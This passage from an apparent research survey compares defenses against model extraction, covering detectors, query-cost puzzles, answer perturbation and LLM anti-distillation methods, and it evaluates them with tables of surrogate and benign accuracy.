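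HODA can fall on either side of that line, depending on the customers. Its false-positive rate was 0.02% for users who submitted CIFAR-10 test images but 5.27% for those who submitted STL10 photographs. In the second case, customers would lose about ten times as many correct answers to blocking as they do to EDM. The provider might also consider answers lost to a blocked account worse than the same number of wrong answers spread across all customers, because a blocked customer is likely to leave.

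For CIFAR-100, the break-even rate depends on which test of EDM one believes. It is about 0.05% of accounts wrongly blocked if EDM loses 0.04 points, as in the original test, and 1.6% if it loses 1.25 points, as in the re-test.

### Later comparisons

No study published by October 2026 appears to train surrogates against both EDM and a detector under the same conditions. *D-ADD* comes closest. Its detector, ADD⁺, extends ADD to adjust for ordinary customers whose images come from a different source. When ADD⁺ flags a query, the service returns a random label instead of blocking the account, so the attacker can use the whole query budget. This removes the main flaw in the HODA comparison.

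KnockoffNets surrogates trained on these answers reached 12.42% on CIFAR-10 and 3.15% on CIFAR-100. The EDM scores for comparison are again the 68.50% and 41.16% from 2021. This time the set-up closely resembles EDM's for the CIFAR tasks, with the same network design, query images and number of queries. The comparison is good evidence that, against an attacker with one account and no images from the task, a detector that acts on what it flags lowers the surrogate's accuracy far more than EDM does.

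The result changes when the attacker has genuine images from the target's task, a case *D-ADD* also tests. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images mixed into the attack, the surrogate reached only 27.46% accuracy against the defense. The paper counts this as robust because a surrogate trained on the answers to those 5,000 images alone reaches 70.48%. But an attacker would notice this too and send only those images. The resulting surrogate is slightly more accurate than the one KnockoffNets gets from EDM, and EDM wouldn't prevent this attack either, since its models agree on genuine images.

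An attacker with 500 genuine images can train a surrogate on those alone to 36.28% accuracy, so D-ADD still limits this attacker to about half the accuracy that KnockoffNets achieves against EDM. A detector's advantage shrinks as the attacker's own collection grows, and on CIFAR-10 it disappears by 5,000 images.

For language models, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tests both perturbation and detection defenses in one benchmark, but it scores the detectors only on how well they classify queries, so it doesn't show how much a detector would weaken the attacker's surrogate.

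### An experiment that could decide it

In a matched experiment, researchers would train a single model and an EDM ensemble on the same task with the same network design, saving the single model's checkpoints for HODA. They would attack the single model without a defense, the single model behind HODA, and the ensemble, using the same images and surrogate starting weights and repeating each run several times. As a control, they would also test a plain limit of 100 queries per account, to separate the detector's effect from that of a smaller query budget.

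The experiment should compare the two defenses at settings where ordinary customers lose the same number of correct answers. Kariyappa and colleagues found that training EDM's models to disagree more strongly hardly changes benign accuracy, so it is easier to adjust HODA's threshold until blocking takes away as many correct answers as EDM does. Some simulated customers should submit images that differ harmlessly from the training data, as the STL10 photographs do. The experiment also has to specify how many queries the service answers between an alarm and the block.

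The attacker should have a fixed amount of money instead of a fixed number of queries, and should know which defense is in place. The total cost is

S = p · Q + c · K,

where p is the fee per query, Q the number of queries, c the price of an account and K the number of accounts. For each defense, the researchers would let the attacker spend S in the most effective way, whether on altered copies of images, ordinary images to mix in, or more accounts.

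If a query costs a tenth of a cent and an account costs a dollar, an attacker with $250 can buy 227 accounts and about 22,500 unaltered answers against HODA. Against EDM, the same budget covers nearly all of the 250,000 queries for the averaging attack. If accounts cost ten cents instead, $250 buys more than the full 50,000 answers from the HODA service, and the detector has no effect on the surrogate. The experiment would have to cover a range of account prices and report the best surrogate at each, along with the average.

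*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* mentions a June 2026 position paper by Kurmanji and colleagues that argues for evaluating attacks and defenses together under the constraints of a real prediction interface. Their proposed benchmark for language models, which they have not run, would treat detection and the provider's intervention as separate steps. The HODA comparison lacks this distinction.

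## Can perturbation and detection be combined?

A provider that blocks flagged accounts shuts out a legitimate customer with every false alarm. When HODA's simulated customers sent photographs from a different collection, automatic blocking would have closed the accounts of one in 19 of them. The provider could instead alter an account's answers more the more suspicious the account looks. A wrongly suspected customer would then keep the service and get slightly worse answers, while an account that looks very much like an attacker's would get answers nearly useless for training. Adaptive Misinformation was an early combination of this kind, but it assesses each query separately and barely adjusts the amount of alteration to the level of suspicion.

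### Answers that worsen with suspicion

In HODA, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues use an account's distance from normal use only to decide whether to flag the account, but a provider could also scale a perturbation with that distance. In an invented example, the provider leaves answers unchanged up to a distance of 0.10. Beyond that, the L1 distortion ε rises linearly to 1.0 at a distance of 0.30. The provider applies this distortion by moving ε/2 of the probability from the top class to the least likely one. Three accounts each send an image whose unperturbed answer is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10).

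| Account (invented) | Distance | Distortion ε | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 0.03 | 0 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) |
| Customer with an unusual camera | 0.16 | 0.30 | (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) |
| Attacker | 0.40 | 1.0 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) |

HODA-11's real threshold for CIFAR-10 was 0.154 after 100 queries, so a provider that blocked automatically at that threshold would have shut out the second customer. On the sliding scale, this customer still gets the right class, with 15 points less confidence, while the attacker gets a wrong label.

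The scale has to depend on how many queries an account has sent, because small samples are noisy. In HODA's calibration on CIFAR-10, the largest distance among random sets of normal images was 0.290 for sets of 50 and 0.154 for sets of 100. A provider that applied the hypothetical scale after 50 queries could give an ordinary customer almost the full distortion.

A sliding scale also has the weaknesses of both its parts. An attacker who spreads queries over many accounts and stops using each one before its first check gets only true answers. An attacker can also send the same image from a suspected account and a fresh one, compare the two answers, and work out the distortion. A rule as simple as the one above is then easy to undo, so the provider would need a perturbation that merges different answers, as ModelGuard-S does.

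### QUEEN's ration of typical queries

*QUEEN* (2024) guards the region where queries look most like the training data, whereas HODA and VarDetect treat queries as suspicious when they look unlike it. QUEEN's researchers split the MNIST training images into four groups by how typical they were of their class. Classifiers trained on the least typical images were significantly less accurate than those trained on the most typical ones. The researchers concluded that true answers to typical queries are the most useful to an attacker.

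To find out how typical a query is, QUEEN takes its features from the target model and uses a small extra network to reduce them to a point z on a plane. For each class, the provider has already computed the centre c of the training images on this plane and their average distance d̄ from it. The circle of radius d̄ around the centre is the sensitive region. A query inside the circle has the sensitivity

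s = ½ · erfc((‖z − c‖ − d̄) / d̄),

where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls smoothly from 2 to 0. The sensitivity is 0.92 at the centre, 0.76 halfway out and 0.50 at the edge.

QUEEN then adds up how much of the circle a user's queries have covered. Each query covers a small disc whose radius is r · s, where r is a setting, so the total for a class is

S = (r² / d̄²) · Σ s².

A query within r of a recorded one adds nothing. If r were a twentieth of d̄ and every query fell halfway out, each would add 0.0014. The user would then reach the threshold of 0.2 used in the main experiments after about 140 queries for that class.

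Until then, queries inside the circle get true answers. Queries outside it always get altered ones. QUEEN moves their features step by step towards the centre of the most distant class and stops just before the top label would change. The customer gets the same class as before, but with a probability close to a tie. (The paper's introduction gives a simpler version, in which QUEEN treats all queries this way until a class reaches the threshold. The detailed algorithm differs.)

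Above the threshold, QUEEN tries to make the surrogate unlearn. It returns

ỹ = 2p − y,

where y is the true answer and p is what the surrogate currently predicts. The difference ỹ − p, which sets the direction of the training step, equals p − y, the exact opposite of the correct step. For a surrogate that gives each of three classes one third, the true answer (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (−0.03, 0.47, 0.57). Probabilities can't be negative, so QUEEN returns the valid answer that points most nearly the same way, (0, 0.45, 0.55). The resulting step is still within one degree of the exact opposite.

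The provider doesn't know p, so it estimates p by averaging the predictions of shadow models, which are small networks trained briefly on separate parts of the training data. If this average gives the right class the highest probability, the reversed answer may do so too. With p = (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the same true answer becomes (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). This probably explains why customers who send typical images lose few correct labels.

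### How much QUEEN protects

The researchers attacked four target models with two query methods, the stronger of which was KnockoffNets with 50,000 queries. The table shows surrogate accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker trains on the returned answers, when the attacker keeps only the top labels, and when the attacker uses the strongest of seven training methods. Three of the seven try to recover the true answers. EMDP adds noise designed for differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what answers reveal about training data.

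| Defense | Returned answers | Top labels only | Strongest attack | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.42% | 83.78% | 87.42% | 92.74% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 85.33% | 83.78% | 85.91% | 92.74% |
| MAD | 84.58% | 83.78% | 87.24% | 92.74% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 83.17% | 82.11% | 86.93% | 90.15% |
| Hard labels | 83.78% | 83.78% | 85.24% | 92.74% |
| Rounding | 86.77% | 83.78% | 87.45% | 92.74% |
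| EMDP | 66.15% | 83.78% | 86.43% | 92.74% |
| ModelGuard-W | 74.88% | 83.78% | 85.16% | 92.74% |
| QUEEN | 10.00% | 81.17% | 84.24% | 90.01% |

A surrogate trained directly on QUEEN's answers does no better than guessing, and no other defense in the table lowers accuracy nearly as much. But the attacker would quickly notice the failure, and could bring accuracy back to 81.17% by keeping only the top labels. Under the strongest attack, QUEEN leaves the surrogate just one point less accurate than hard labels do, and it lowers customers' benign accuracy by 2.73 points, a loss that hard labels avoid.

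QUEEN does better on the other three tasks. This table gives surrogate accuracy under the strongest attack on each defense.

| Target's task | None | Hard labels | ModelGuard-W | QUEEN | Benign accuracy lost with QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.42% | 85.24% | 85.16% | 84.24% | 2.73 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.74% | 61.43% | 59.11% | 58.37% | 1.89 points |
| CUB200 | 80.79% | 76.51% | 76.47% | 70.19% | 1.71 points |
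| Caltech256 | 83.57% | 76.04% | 78.34% | 72.44% | 3.68 points |

QUEEN compares best with hard labels on the bird classifier, where it lowers surrogate accuracy by 6.3 points more than they do and lowers benign accuracy by 1.7 points. On Caltech256, it lowers surrogate accuracy by 3.6 points more than hard labels do, but benign accuracy falls by 3.7 points. Only QUEEN and Adaptive Misinformation lower benign accuracy, so the defenses aren't being compared at equal benign accuracy.

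Altering the features never changes the top class, so all of QUEEN's loss of benign accuracy must come from reversed answers. These go only to queries inside the sensitive circles, where most ordinary customers' images should fall. The total S never decreases, so a long-term customer with varied, typical images could eventually cross the threshold, as an attacker would. Raising the threshold gives more of these customers true answers, but in the researchers' tests surrogate accuracy rose along with benign accuracy.

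### Watching the order of the queries

The Hybrid Stateful Ensemble (HSE), which *DiMEx* introduced in January 2026, combines the agreement check between models described earlier with a detector that analyzes the order of an account's queries. The second detector targets attackers who use an image generator to search for informative queries, adjusting each new image based on the previous answers. Each image can look natural on its own, but the search may move steadily in one direction.

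HSE keeps the features h of the account's last k queries and computes the step from each to the next, vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. It then averages the cosine of the angle between consecutive steps. A search that keeps moving in the same direction scores close to 1. According to the paper, ordinary customers score about 0 because their queries are independent of one another. The expected score for independent queries is closer to −½, because one step leads to an image and the next leads away from it. This error is harmless because it puts ordinary customers further from a steady search than the paper assumes.

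The drift check has more serious gaps. If a KnockoffNets attacker draws photographs at random, the queries show no drift, so only the first check could catch the attack. An attacker who searches step by step could hide the direction by sending unrelated images in between. The simulated users whom PRADA wrongly flagged for sending pictures of an approaching traffic sign could also show a steady drift, so this check might wrongly flag them too.

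HSE, as published, is only a detector. Its algorithm returns either the normal prediction or a flag, and the paper doesn't describe altering predictions for suspicious users. A provider could use the drift score to set the size of a perturbation.

The paper's main result is that HSE lowers the "attack success rate" on CIFAR-10 from 84.9% without a defense to 21.6%. The agreement check alone lowers it to 55.4%, the drift check alone to 41.2%, and PRADA to 61.2%. The paper never defines this rate, so the 21.6% can't be compared with the surrogate accuracies of other defenses. The rate can't be the share of attackers who escape detection, because that would be 100% without a defense. It might be fidelity, but none of the fidelity scores the paper reports for this attack on CIFAR-10 is 84.9%. The paper also reports a 1.4-point drop in accuracy for legitimate users, presumably from withheld answers,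 but no false-positive rate.

### Making suspicious users compute

A provider can also respond to suspicion without changing its predictions. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, make users solve a puzzle before they can read a prediction, with harder puzzles for suspicious accounts.

The puzzle is a version of HashCash, which Bitcoin also uses. The service sends a string, and the user's computer has to find an ending that makes the hash of the combined string start with k zero bits. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero bit doubles the work. The service can check the solution by computing a single hash.

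To set the puzzle's difficulty, the provider trains many "teacher" models (50 for CIFAR-10) on separate parts of its training data and lets them vote on each query. The answer reveals little if the vote is nearly unanimous and more if it is split. The provider measures how much each answer reveals with a method from differential privacy, adds up the results for each account, and compares the total with that expected of an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the gap between the two totals.

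The next table shows how this affected the total time for a set of queries. The surrogates of ordinary users are trained on the answers to randomly chosen images from the target's own task. The MixMatch attack trains its surrogate on such images and an equal number of unlabelled ones, which it does not send to the service.

| Target's task | User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Surrogate accuracy |
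|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 10,000 | 74 s | 84 s | 98.4% |
| | KnockoffNets | 10,000 | 74 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
| House numbers | Ordinary | 24,000 | 833 s | 859 s | 95.6% |
| | KnockoffNets | 24,000 | 833 s | 33,413 s | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| | KnockoffNets | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.0% |
| | KnockoffNets | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |
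| | MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |

Ordinary users wait between 3% and 23% longer, well below the doubling that Dziedzic and colleagues consider acceptable. KnockoffNets attackers wait 40 to 289 times as long. The relative increase is smaller for attacks that generate their own images, because these were already slow. On CIFAR-10, 20 million generated queries take 34 days instead of four.

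Surrogate accuracy is the same with or without the puzzles, because the answers don't change. The puzzles protect the model only if attackers give up, and the time listed in the table may not be long enough to make them. The 86,185 seconds for the 87.8% surrogate are about 24 hours on one machine. At an assumed ten cents an hour, that costs $2.40, and the attacker can divide the puzzles among several machines to finish sooner. The provider could make the puzzles harder, but ordinary users would also wait longer.

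False alarms have comparatively mild consequences. A customer whose images looked as unusual as those of the KnockoffNets attacker on CIFAR-10 would wait an average of 2.7 seconds per query over 9,000 queries. That delay would hardly bother someone who sends one photo at a time, but it would bother a business with a large archive. Dziedzic and colleagues didn't test customers with unusual images, since their ordinary users all sent images from the target model's own task.

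Opening more accounts does help the attacker here, because puzzle difficulty depends on each account's history and a new account starts without a gap. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account, but those puzzles would be easy. They also suggest setting the difficulty for each query regardless of the account's history, but leave this for future work.

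### When both parts rely on the same sign

Combining the defenses can't solve the problem shown in the MixMatch row. This attacker gets the most accurate CIFAR-10 surrogate in the table, yet because its queries are ordinary images, it faces the same overhead as an ordinary user, about 24%. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that an attacker may not be able to collect such images. If it can, the puzzles stop the weaker attack but not MixMatch.

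An attacker using unrelated images can sometimes wait no longer than an ordinary user. In one test on the house-number classifier, the attacker knew exactly how much each query would add to the account's cost and chose the ImageNet photographs that added least. With 25,000 queries and a slightly different cost measure, this attacker waited 254 seconds, compared with 257 for an ordinary user, and still got a surrogate with 88.3% accuracy. An attacker who chose ImageNet photographs at random reached 92.5% but waited 247,506 seconds. Choosing low-cost photographs worked much less well on CIFAR-10, where the attacker still waited 139,208 seconds. A real attacker would have to estimate the costs.

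Combining two defenses is much stronger than using one only if they fail against different attackers. If each lets one attacker in ten through, one in a hundred gets past both when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they fail against the same attackers. A detector that looks for out-of-distribution (OOD) queries, combined with a perturbation applied only to the queries it flags, is close to the second case. If the attacker sends in-distribution images, the detector doesn't flag them, so their outputs aren't perturbed. Adding EDM wouldn't help, because its models agree on in-distribution images.

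EDM would help against an attacker who uses many accounts, since it doesn't depend on who sends a query. Perturbation can therefore compensate when the detector fails because of how the attacker arranges the queries, but not when both defenses fail because of the images in the queries. QUEEN and MISLEADER are partial exceptions, because QUEEN also counts typical queries and MISLEADER prepares for queries close to the training data. Both defenses have to protect the model on the same images that customers need good answers for.

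For some models, the provider can't define an ordinary query. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) makes this point about encoders, whose outputs customers use for their own tasks. Any image might suit some customer's task, so there is no normal use against which to measure an account's queries. Calibrated proof of work is also hard to apply to encoders, because it estimates how much an answer reveals from class probabilities, which encoders don't produce.

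## Do the results carry over to large language models?

A large language model (LLM) returns text instead of a class. It writes the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from those probabilities. Customers of a text-only service see the tokens but not the probabilities.

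An LLM's answer is therefore a long series of hard labels. The provider returns no probabilities that it could perturb, so it can only change the words, which are what the customer is paying for.

The attack itself hardly changes. The attacker sends prompts, stores the answers and trains a smaller LLM to reproduce them by minimising

L = −Σₜ log p(rₜ | q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁),

where q is the prompt, rₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and p is the surrogate's probability for that token. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with one hard label per token. Papers on LLMs usually call the attack unauthorised distillation.

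For LLMs, surrogate accuracy is the share of test questions that the surrogate answers correctly, often averaged over several tasks. Fidelity is measured by the similarity between texts, because two long answers almost never match word for word. Defenses also usually can't reduce an LLM surrogate to guessing. An image surrogate trained on useless answers ends up guessing, but an LLM surrogate is usually a capable model before the attack starts. If training on the target's answers makes it worse, the attacker can go back to the original model.

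### Changing the odds of the next token

Attackers particularly want reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some LLMs write before their final answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) protects these traces by changing how the target model samples tokens.

The provider keeps a model with parameters θ as a stand-in for the surrogate. A loss ℓ measures how badly the stand-in does on a task such as mathematics. Training the stand-in on a token x changes ℓ roughly in proportion to ⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p(x)⟩, so a positive value means that learning the token makes the stand-in worse at the task. GRAD² used the same kind of inner product for image classifiers, but with an arbitrary direction in place of ∇ℓ.

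Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead make a second copy of the stand-in and shift its parameters slightly in the direction g = ∇ℓ, which makes it worse at the task. The score of a token is then

Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε,

where ε is a small step. Tokens that the worse copy is more likely to write get a high score. Running both copies once gives the scores of all tokens. The service then draws the next token with a probability proportional to

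exp(log p_T(x) / τ + λ · Δ(x)),

where p_T is the target model's own probability, τ is the temperature (a higher value makes the draw more random), and λ sets the strength of the defense.

Suppose the target model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the temperature is 1, and λ · Δ is −0.5, 0 and 1 respectively. The new probabilities are 0.47, 0.22 and 0.30. The service samples the third token three times as often as before, although the first is still the most likely.

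Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The surrogate had 3 billion parameters and came from a different model family than the stand-in. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. For comparison, they degraded the traces by raising the temperature. This pushed the surrogate below its accuracy before training only when the target model's own accuracy fell to 20%, whereas antidistillation sampling did so with the target at 70%.

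That is much better than the result with random noise, but the defense still lowers the target model's accuracy substantially. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model answers 88.8% of GSM8K questions correctly without a defense.

Accuracy also understates the damage because it counts only the final answer. Savani and colleagues show sample traces at several defense strengths. When the target model still gets 82.0% of answers right, the trace is readable apart from a stray "beverage" and a customer renamed "Stingy Betty". At 70.8%, the trace for a question about a painter's sales opens by repeating the word "fiber" and claims that the model can only handle a certain kind of web request, then solves the problem correctly. The trace from temperature sampling at about the same accuracy is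 readable throughout. These are single examples, but a user who wants to check the working would not accept the "fiber" trace.

### Retraining the last layer

*DOGe* (2025) changes the model instead of how tokens are drawn from it. The provider retrains only the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into token probabilities. The layer is trained to keep predicting the correct text in the training data while making its token probabilities differ as much as possible from those of several stand-in surrogates.

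This adds no work per query, but, as Ma and colleagues point out, the provider has to retrain the layer to make the defense stronger or weaker. With antidistillation sampling, the provider could instead raise λ for one suspicious account and leave it at zero for everyone else.

Ma and colleagues had another LLM grade 150 traces from each method for coherence, naturalness and readability, on a scale from 1 to 5. The original traces scored 4.01 overall, those from antidistillation sampling 2.71, and those from DOGe 2.40. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is low when a reference model can easily predict a text and is often used as a measure of fluency. DOGe's traces looked more fluent than the originals by this measure, with a perplexity of 1.42 compared with 2.33, because they contained long runs of the same phrase, which are very easy to predict.

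*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) concludes that the target's accuracy is not enough to judge such a defense, because an unnatural trace is harder to imitate but also less useful to a customer. Clumsy changes also help an attacker who filters out traces that look tampered with. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore includes detectability in its model of the contest between provider and attacker, and changes only a few influential parts of each trace.

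### Rewriting the finished trace

Ma and colleagues have a second LLM rewrite the target model's normal trace before the customer sees it. They searched automatically for the best rewriting instruction over five rounds. In each round, an LLM proposed new instructions, and the researchers scored each one by training three small stand-in models on the rewritten traces and measuring how much accuracy the models lost. The best-scoring instruction was to use esoteric, formal and densely technical vocabulary.

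The table shows surrogate accuracy after training on the original traces, on the rewritten ones, and on the final answers without any reasoning.

| Task | Surrogate | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
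| | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

Rewriting lowers surrogate accuracy by up to 61.3 points. It also raises the target model's own accuracy, by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH, because the rewriter, with 120 billion parameters, corrects some of the mistakes made by the target, which has 7 billion. A provider that owned both models would sell access to the larger one instead of the target.

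In two fairer experiments, the target model rewrote its own traces. With the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the accuracy of the Llama-3.2-3B surrogate fell from 57.7% to 30.2% and benign accuracy from 88.8% to 88.1%. With the larger model, surrogate accuracy fell from 54.5% to 19.9% and benign accuracy from 93.5% to 93.3%. The first experiment reduced surrogate accuracy by 27.5 points and benign accuracy by only 0.7, a better ratio than almost any image defense achieved, though the provider has to generate every trace twice.

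These figures may understate the loss to customers. The full instruction asks the rewriter to obscure the trace for non-specialists, and many paying customers are non-specialists. The grading LLM rated the rewritten traces 3.73 for readability, compared with 3.96 for the originals, but an LLM trained on millions of technical papers is a poor substitute for a student trying to follow a proof.

It isn't clear why the method works so well. When Ma and colleagues asked the target model to write in the same obscure style from the start, the surrogate came within 3 points of its normal accuracy, so difficult vocabulary alone doesn't explain the effect. Something about the second pass must be responsible, but the experiments don't show what.

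### Withholding the reasoning

The last column of the table corresponds to the hard-label baseline for image classifiers. In five of the six rows, training on final answers alone gives a worse surrogate than training on rewritten traces. Ma and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that an attacker can't get round their defense by discarding the reasoning. But a provider could also withhold the reasoning, and by this measure it would get the same or better protection without a rewriter. Savani and colleagues mention that the threat of distillation already gives providers a reason to hide token probabilities and summarise traces. As with hard labels, the case for the more elaborate defenses depends on customers needing what the provider would otherwise withhold.

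The scores in that column are low partly because the surrogate learns to answer without reasoning first, so it does badly at mathematics even on problems it could have solved step by step. An attacker could instead let the surrogate write its own reasoning and reward it whenever its final answer matches the target's. Rewriting would do little to stop this because it deliberately keeps the final answers correct.

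This kind of training by reward is called reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a surrogate of half a billion parameters, with antidistillation sampling at three strengths, and concludes that it easily breaks distillation defenses. Ma and colleagues considered only supervised training on traces and left other methods to future work.

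They tested two adaptive attacks within that limit. One ran the rewritten traces through a paraphrasing tool from 2021, and the other gave more weight to the most informative steps. Both made the surrogate worse. A more natural attack would be to have a strong LLM turn the obscure prose back into plain steps, since the rewriter in these experiments is an openly available model.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

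These results come from different set-ups, usually with one attack each. The October 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* puts six attacks and ten defenses in a common framework. The attacker gets 1,000 queries by default. Of the shared prompts, 80% come from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from public question sets on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

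The researchers first compared the attacks without any defense. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy is the average over six tasks. Fidelity is BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two answers. It is rescaled so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1.

| Attack | Source of prompts | What the surrogate learns from | Accuracy | Fidelity |
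|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Shared pool | Full answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Shared pool | Preferring the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Pool prompts placed in templates | The bare answer, without the surrounding text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Three seed prompts, expanded with templates and follow-up questions | Full answers | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Shared pool | Repeated comparison of its own attempts with the target's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 |
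| GAD | Shared pool | Fooling a second model that tries to tell the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

Accuracy and fidelity ranked the attacks in almost the same order for image classifiers, but they don't for LLMs. Model Leeching's accuracy is within a tenth of a point of the highest, but its fidelity is the lowest, because a surrogate can learn to solve a problem without learning to phrase the solution as the target would.

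The number of queries has little effect. SeqKD's surrogate scored 60.70% after 100 queries, 61.10% after 1,000 and 60.54% after 10,000. Model Leeching's fell from 61.68% to 56.30% over the same range. The results tables don't give the surrogate's accuracy before the attack, but judging by these scores, it seems to have had most of its accuracy already.

### The three answer-altering defenses

The benchmark tested the defenses with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B, a version without instruction training, as the surrogate. The table shows surrogate accuracy under three of the attacks.

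| Attack | No defense | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Antidistillation sampling produced the largest reduction in surrogate accuracy, 3.5 points against QEDKS. In two of the nine cases, the surrogate improved. Trace rewriting is the only defense that lowered accuracy against all three attacks, but by less than one point each time. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

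The contrast with the 61 points that Ma and colleagues reported is very large, and much of it probably comes from the test. Their surrogates were trained on mathematics and tested on mathematics problems that required written solutions. In the benchmark, five of the six tasks are multiple choice, and the surrogate's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. Because the surrogate doesn't have to reason in writing on these tasks, damage to its reasoning hardly affects its score.

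The surrogates in the benchmark also learned much less. SeqKD went through its 1,000 answers once, in about 31 updates. Ma and colleagues went through their data four times, with a learning rate 25 times higher. Without a defense, the fidelity of SeqKD's surrogate was −0.019, no better than for unrelated texts, so a defense could not have reduced the copying much. QEDKS trained harder and was the only attack that clearly copied something, with a fidelity of 0.142. It was also the only attack that a defense clearly hurt, as antidistillation sampling lowered its fidelity to −0.074.

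The benchmark therefore shows that the earlier results depend on the attack and the task, but it doesn't refute them. A provider can't use a reduction measured on school mathematics to estimate the reduction for a general chatbot. The benchmark also doesn't measure how useful the altered answers are to customers, so it doesn't show which of the three defenses offers the best tradeoff between protection and usefulness.

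Four of the other defenses try to prove a theft afterwards. Three hide a signal in the answers that should reappear in the surrogate, and the fourth, DuFFin, compares a suspect model's answers with the target's. None of the four was reliable. One detector gave a p-value of about 0.00000003 for a QEDKS surrogate that had trained on unmarked answers, which is strong but false evidence that it had trained on marked ones. DuFFin mostly ranked unrelated models above the stolen ones.

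In this part of the benchmark, the attacker could also rewrite the marked answers before training. Translating them into French and back lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 5 to 11 points, and paraphrasing lowered it by up to 4. Rewriting text loses some of its content, whereas the best recovery attacks on image defenses restored nearly everything.

### Detecting extraction among ordinary prompts

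The benchmark tested three detectors on batches of 50 prompts. Two of them, PRADA and SEAT, were designed for image classifiers. PRADA measured distances between numerical representations of the prompts, and SEAT checked those representations for near-duplicates. The third, MMD, compared each batch with ordinary prompts, using the same discrepancy measure as VarDetect.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
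|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

MMD and SEAT flagged every batch from QEDKS, whose prompts all derive from three seeds and resemble one another. They flagged at most 5% of SeqKD's batches. Their thresholds were set to flag about 5% of ordinary batches, so a detector that couldn't tell SeqKD's batches from ordinary ones would be expected to do as well.

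Detecting out-of-distribution queries seems unlikely to work against SeqKD, whose prompts are mostly questions that real people typed into chatbots. Detectors for image classifiers rely on attackers lacking pictures from the target's task. But a chatbot has no narrow task, and anyone can download a large collection of genuine conversations and send in-distribution queries from the start. HODA and VarDetect also struggled with in-distribution queries, but attackers need no special access to obtain them for LLMs.

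The false-positive rates are very imprecise because the researchers had only four ordinary batches to test on. PRADA's 25% is a single false alarm. Even a detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

Providers have evidence besides the prompts, such as payment details and network addresses, and they sometimes conclude that someone has copied their model. Savani and colleagues cite a January 2025 New York Times report in which OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its model to train a competitor. Such accusations come after the copying, and calculating a detection rate from them would also require knowing how many campaigns nobody noticed.

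### Why the benchmark has no overall score

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* doesn't rank its ten defenses on one scale. It argues that the defenses have different goals, and that a combined score would hide what each one achieves and how it affects the surrogate.

The goals arguably aren't so different. Providers want detectors to stop theft, and the HODA paper scored its detector by how good a surrogate the attacker has when the provider blocks the account.

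But the benchmark's own figures show why that measure would fail here. Suppose a detector caught every QEDKS attacker after 100 queries. In the tests with the Llama models, the surrogate would then have 59.88% accuracy, slightly more than the 59.10% it reaches after 1,000, so a perfect detector would appear to have made things worse. In the HODA experiments, the same cut-off left image surrogates little better than guessing. Surrogate accuracy shows the benefit of stopping an attacker early only if the later queries would have taught the surrogate something that the test measures.

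### A trap for curious attackers

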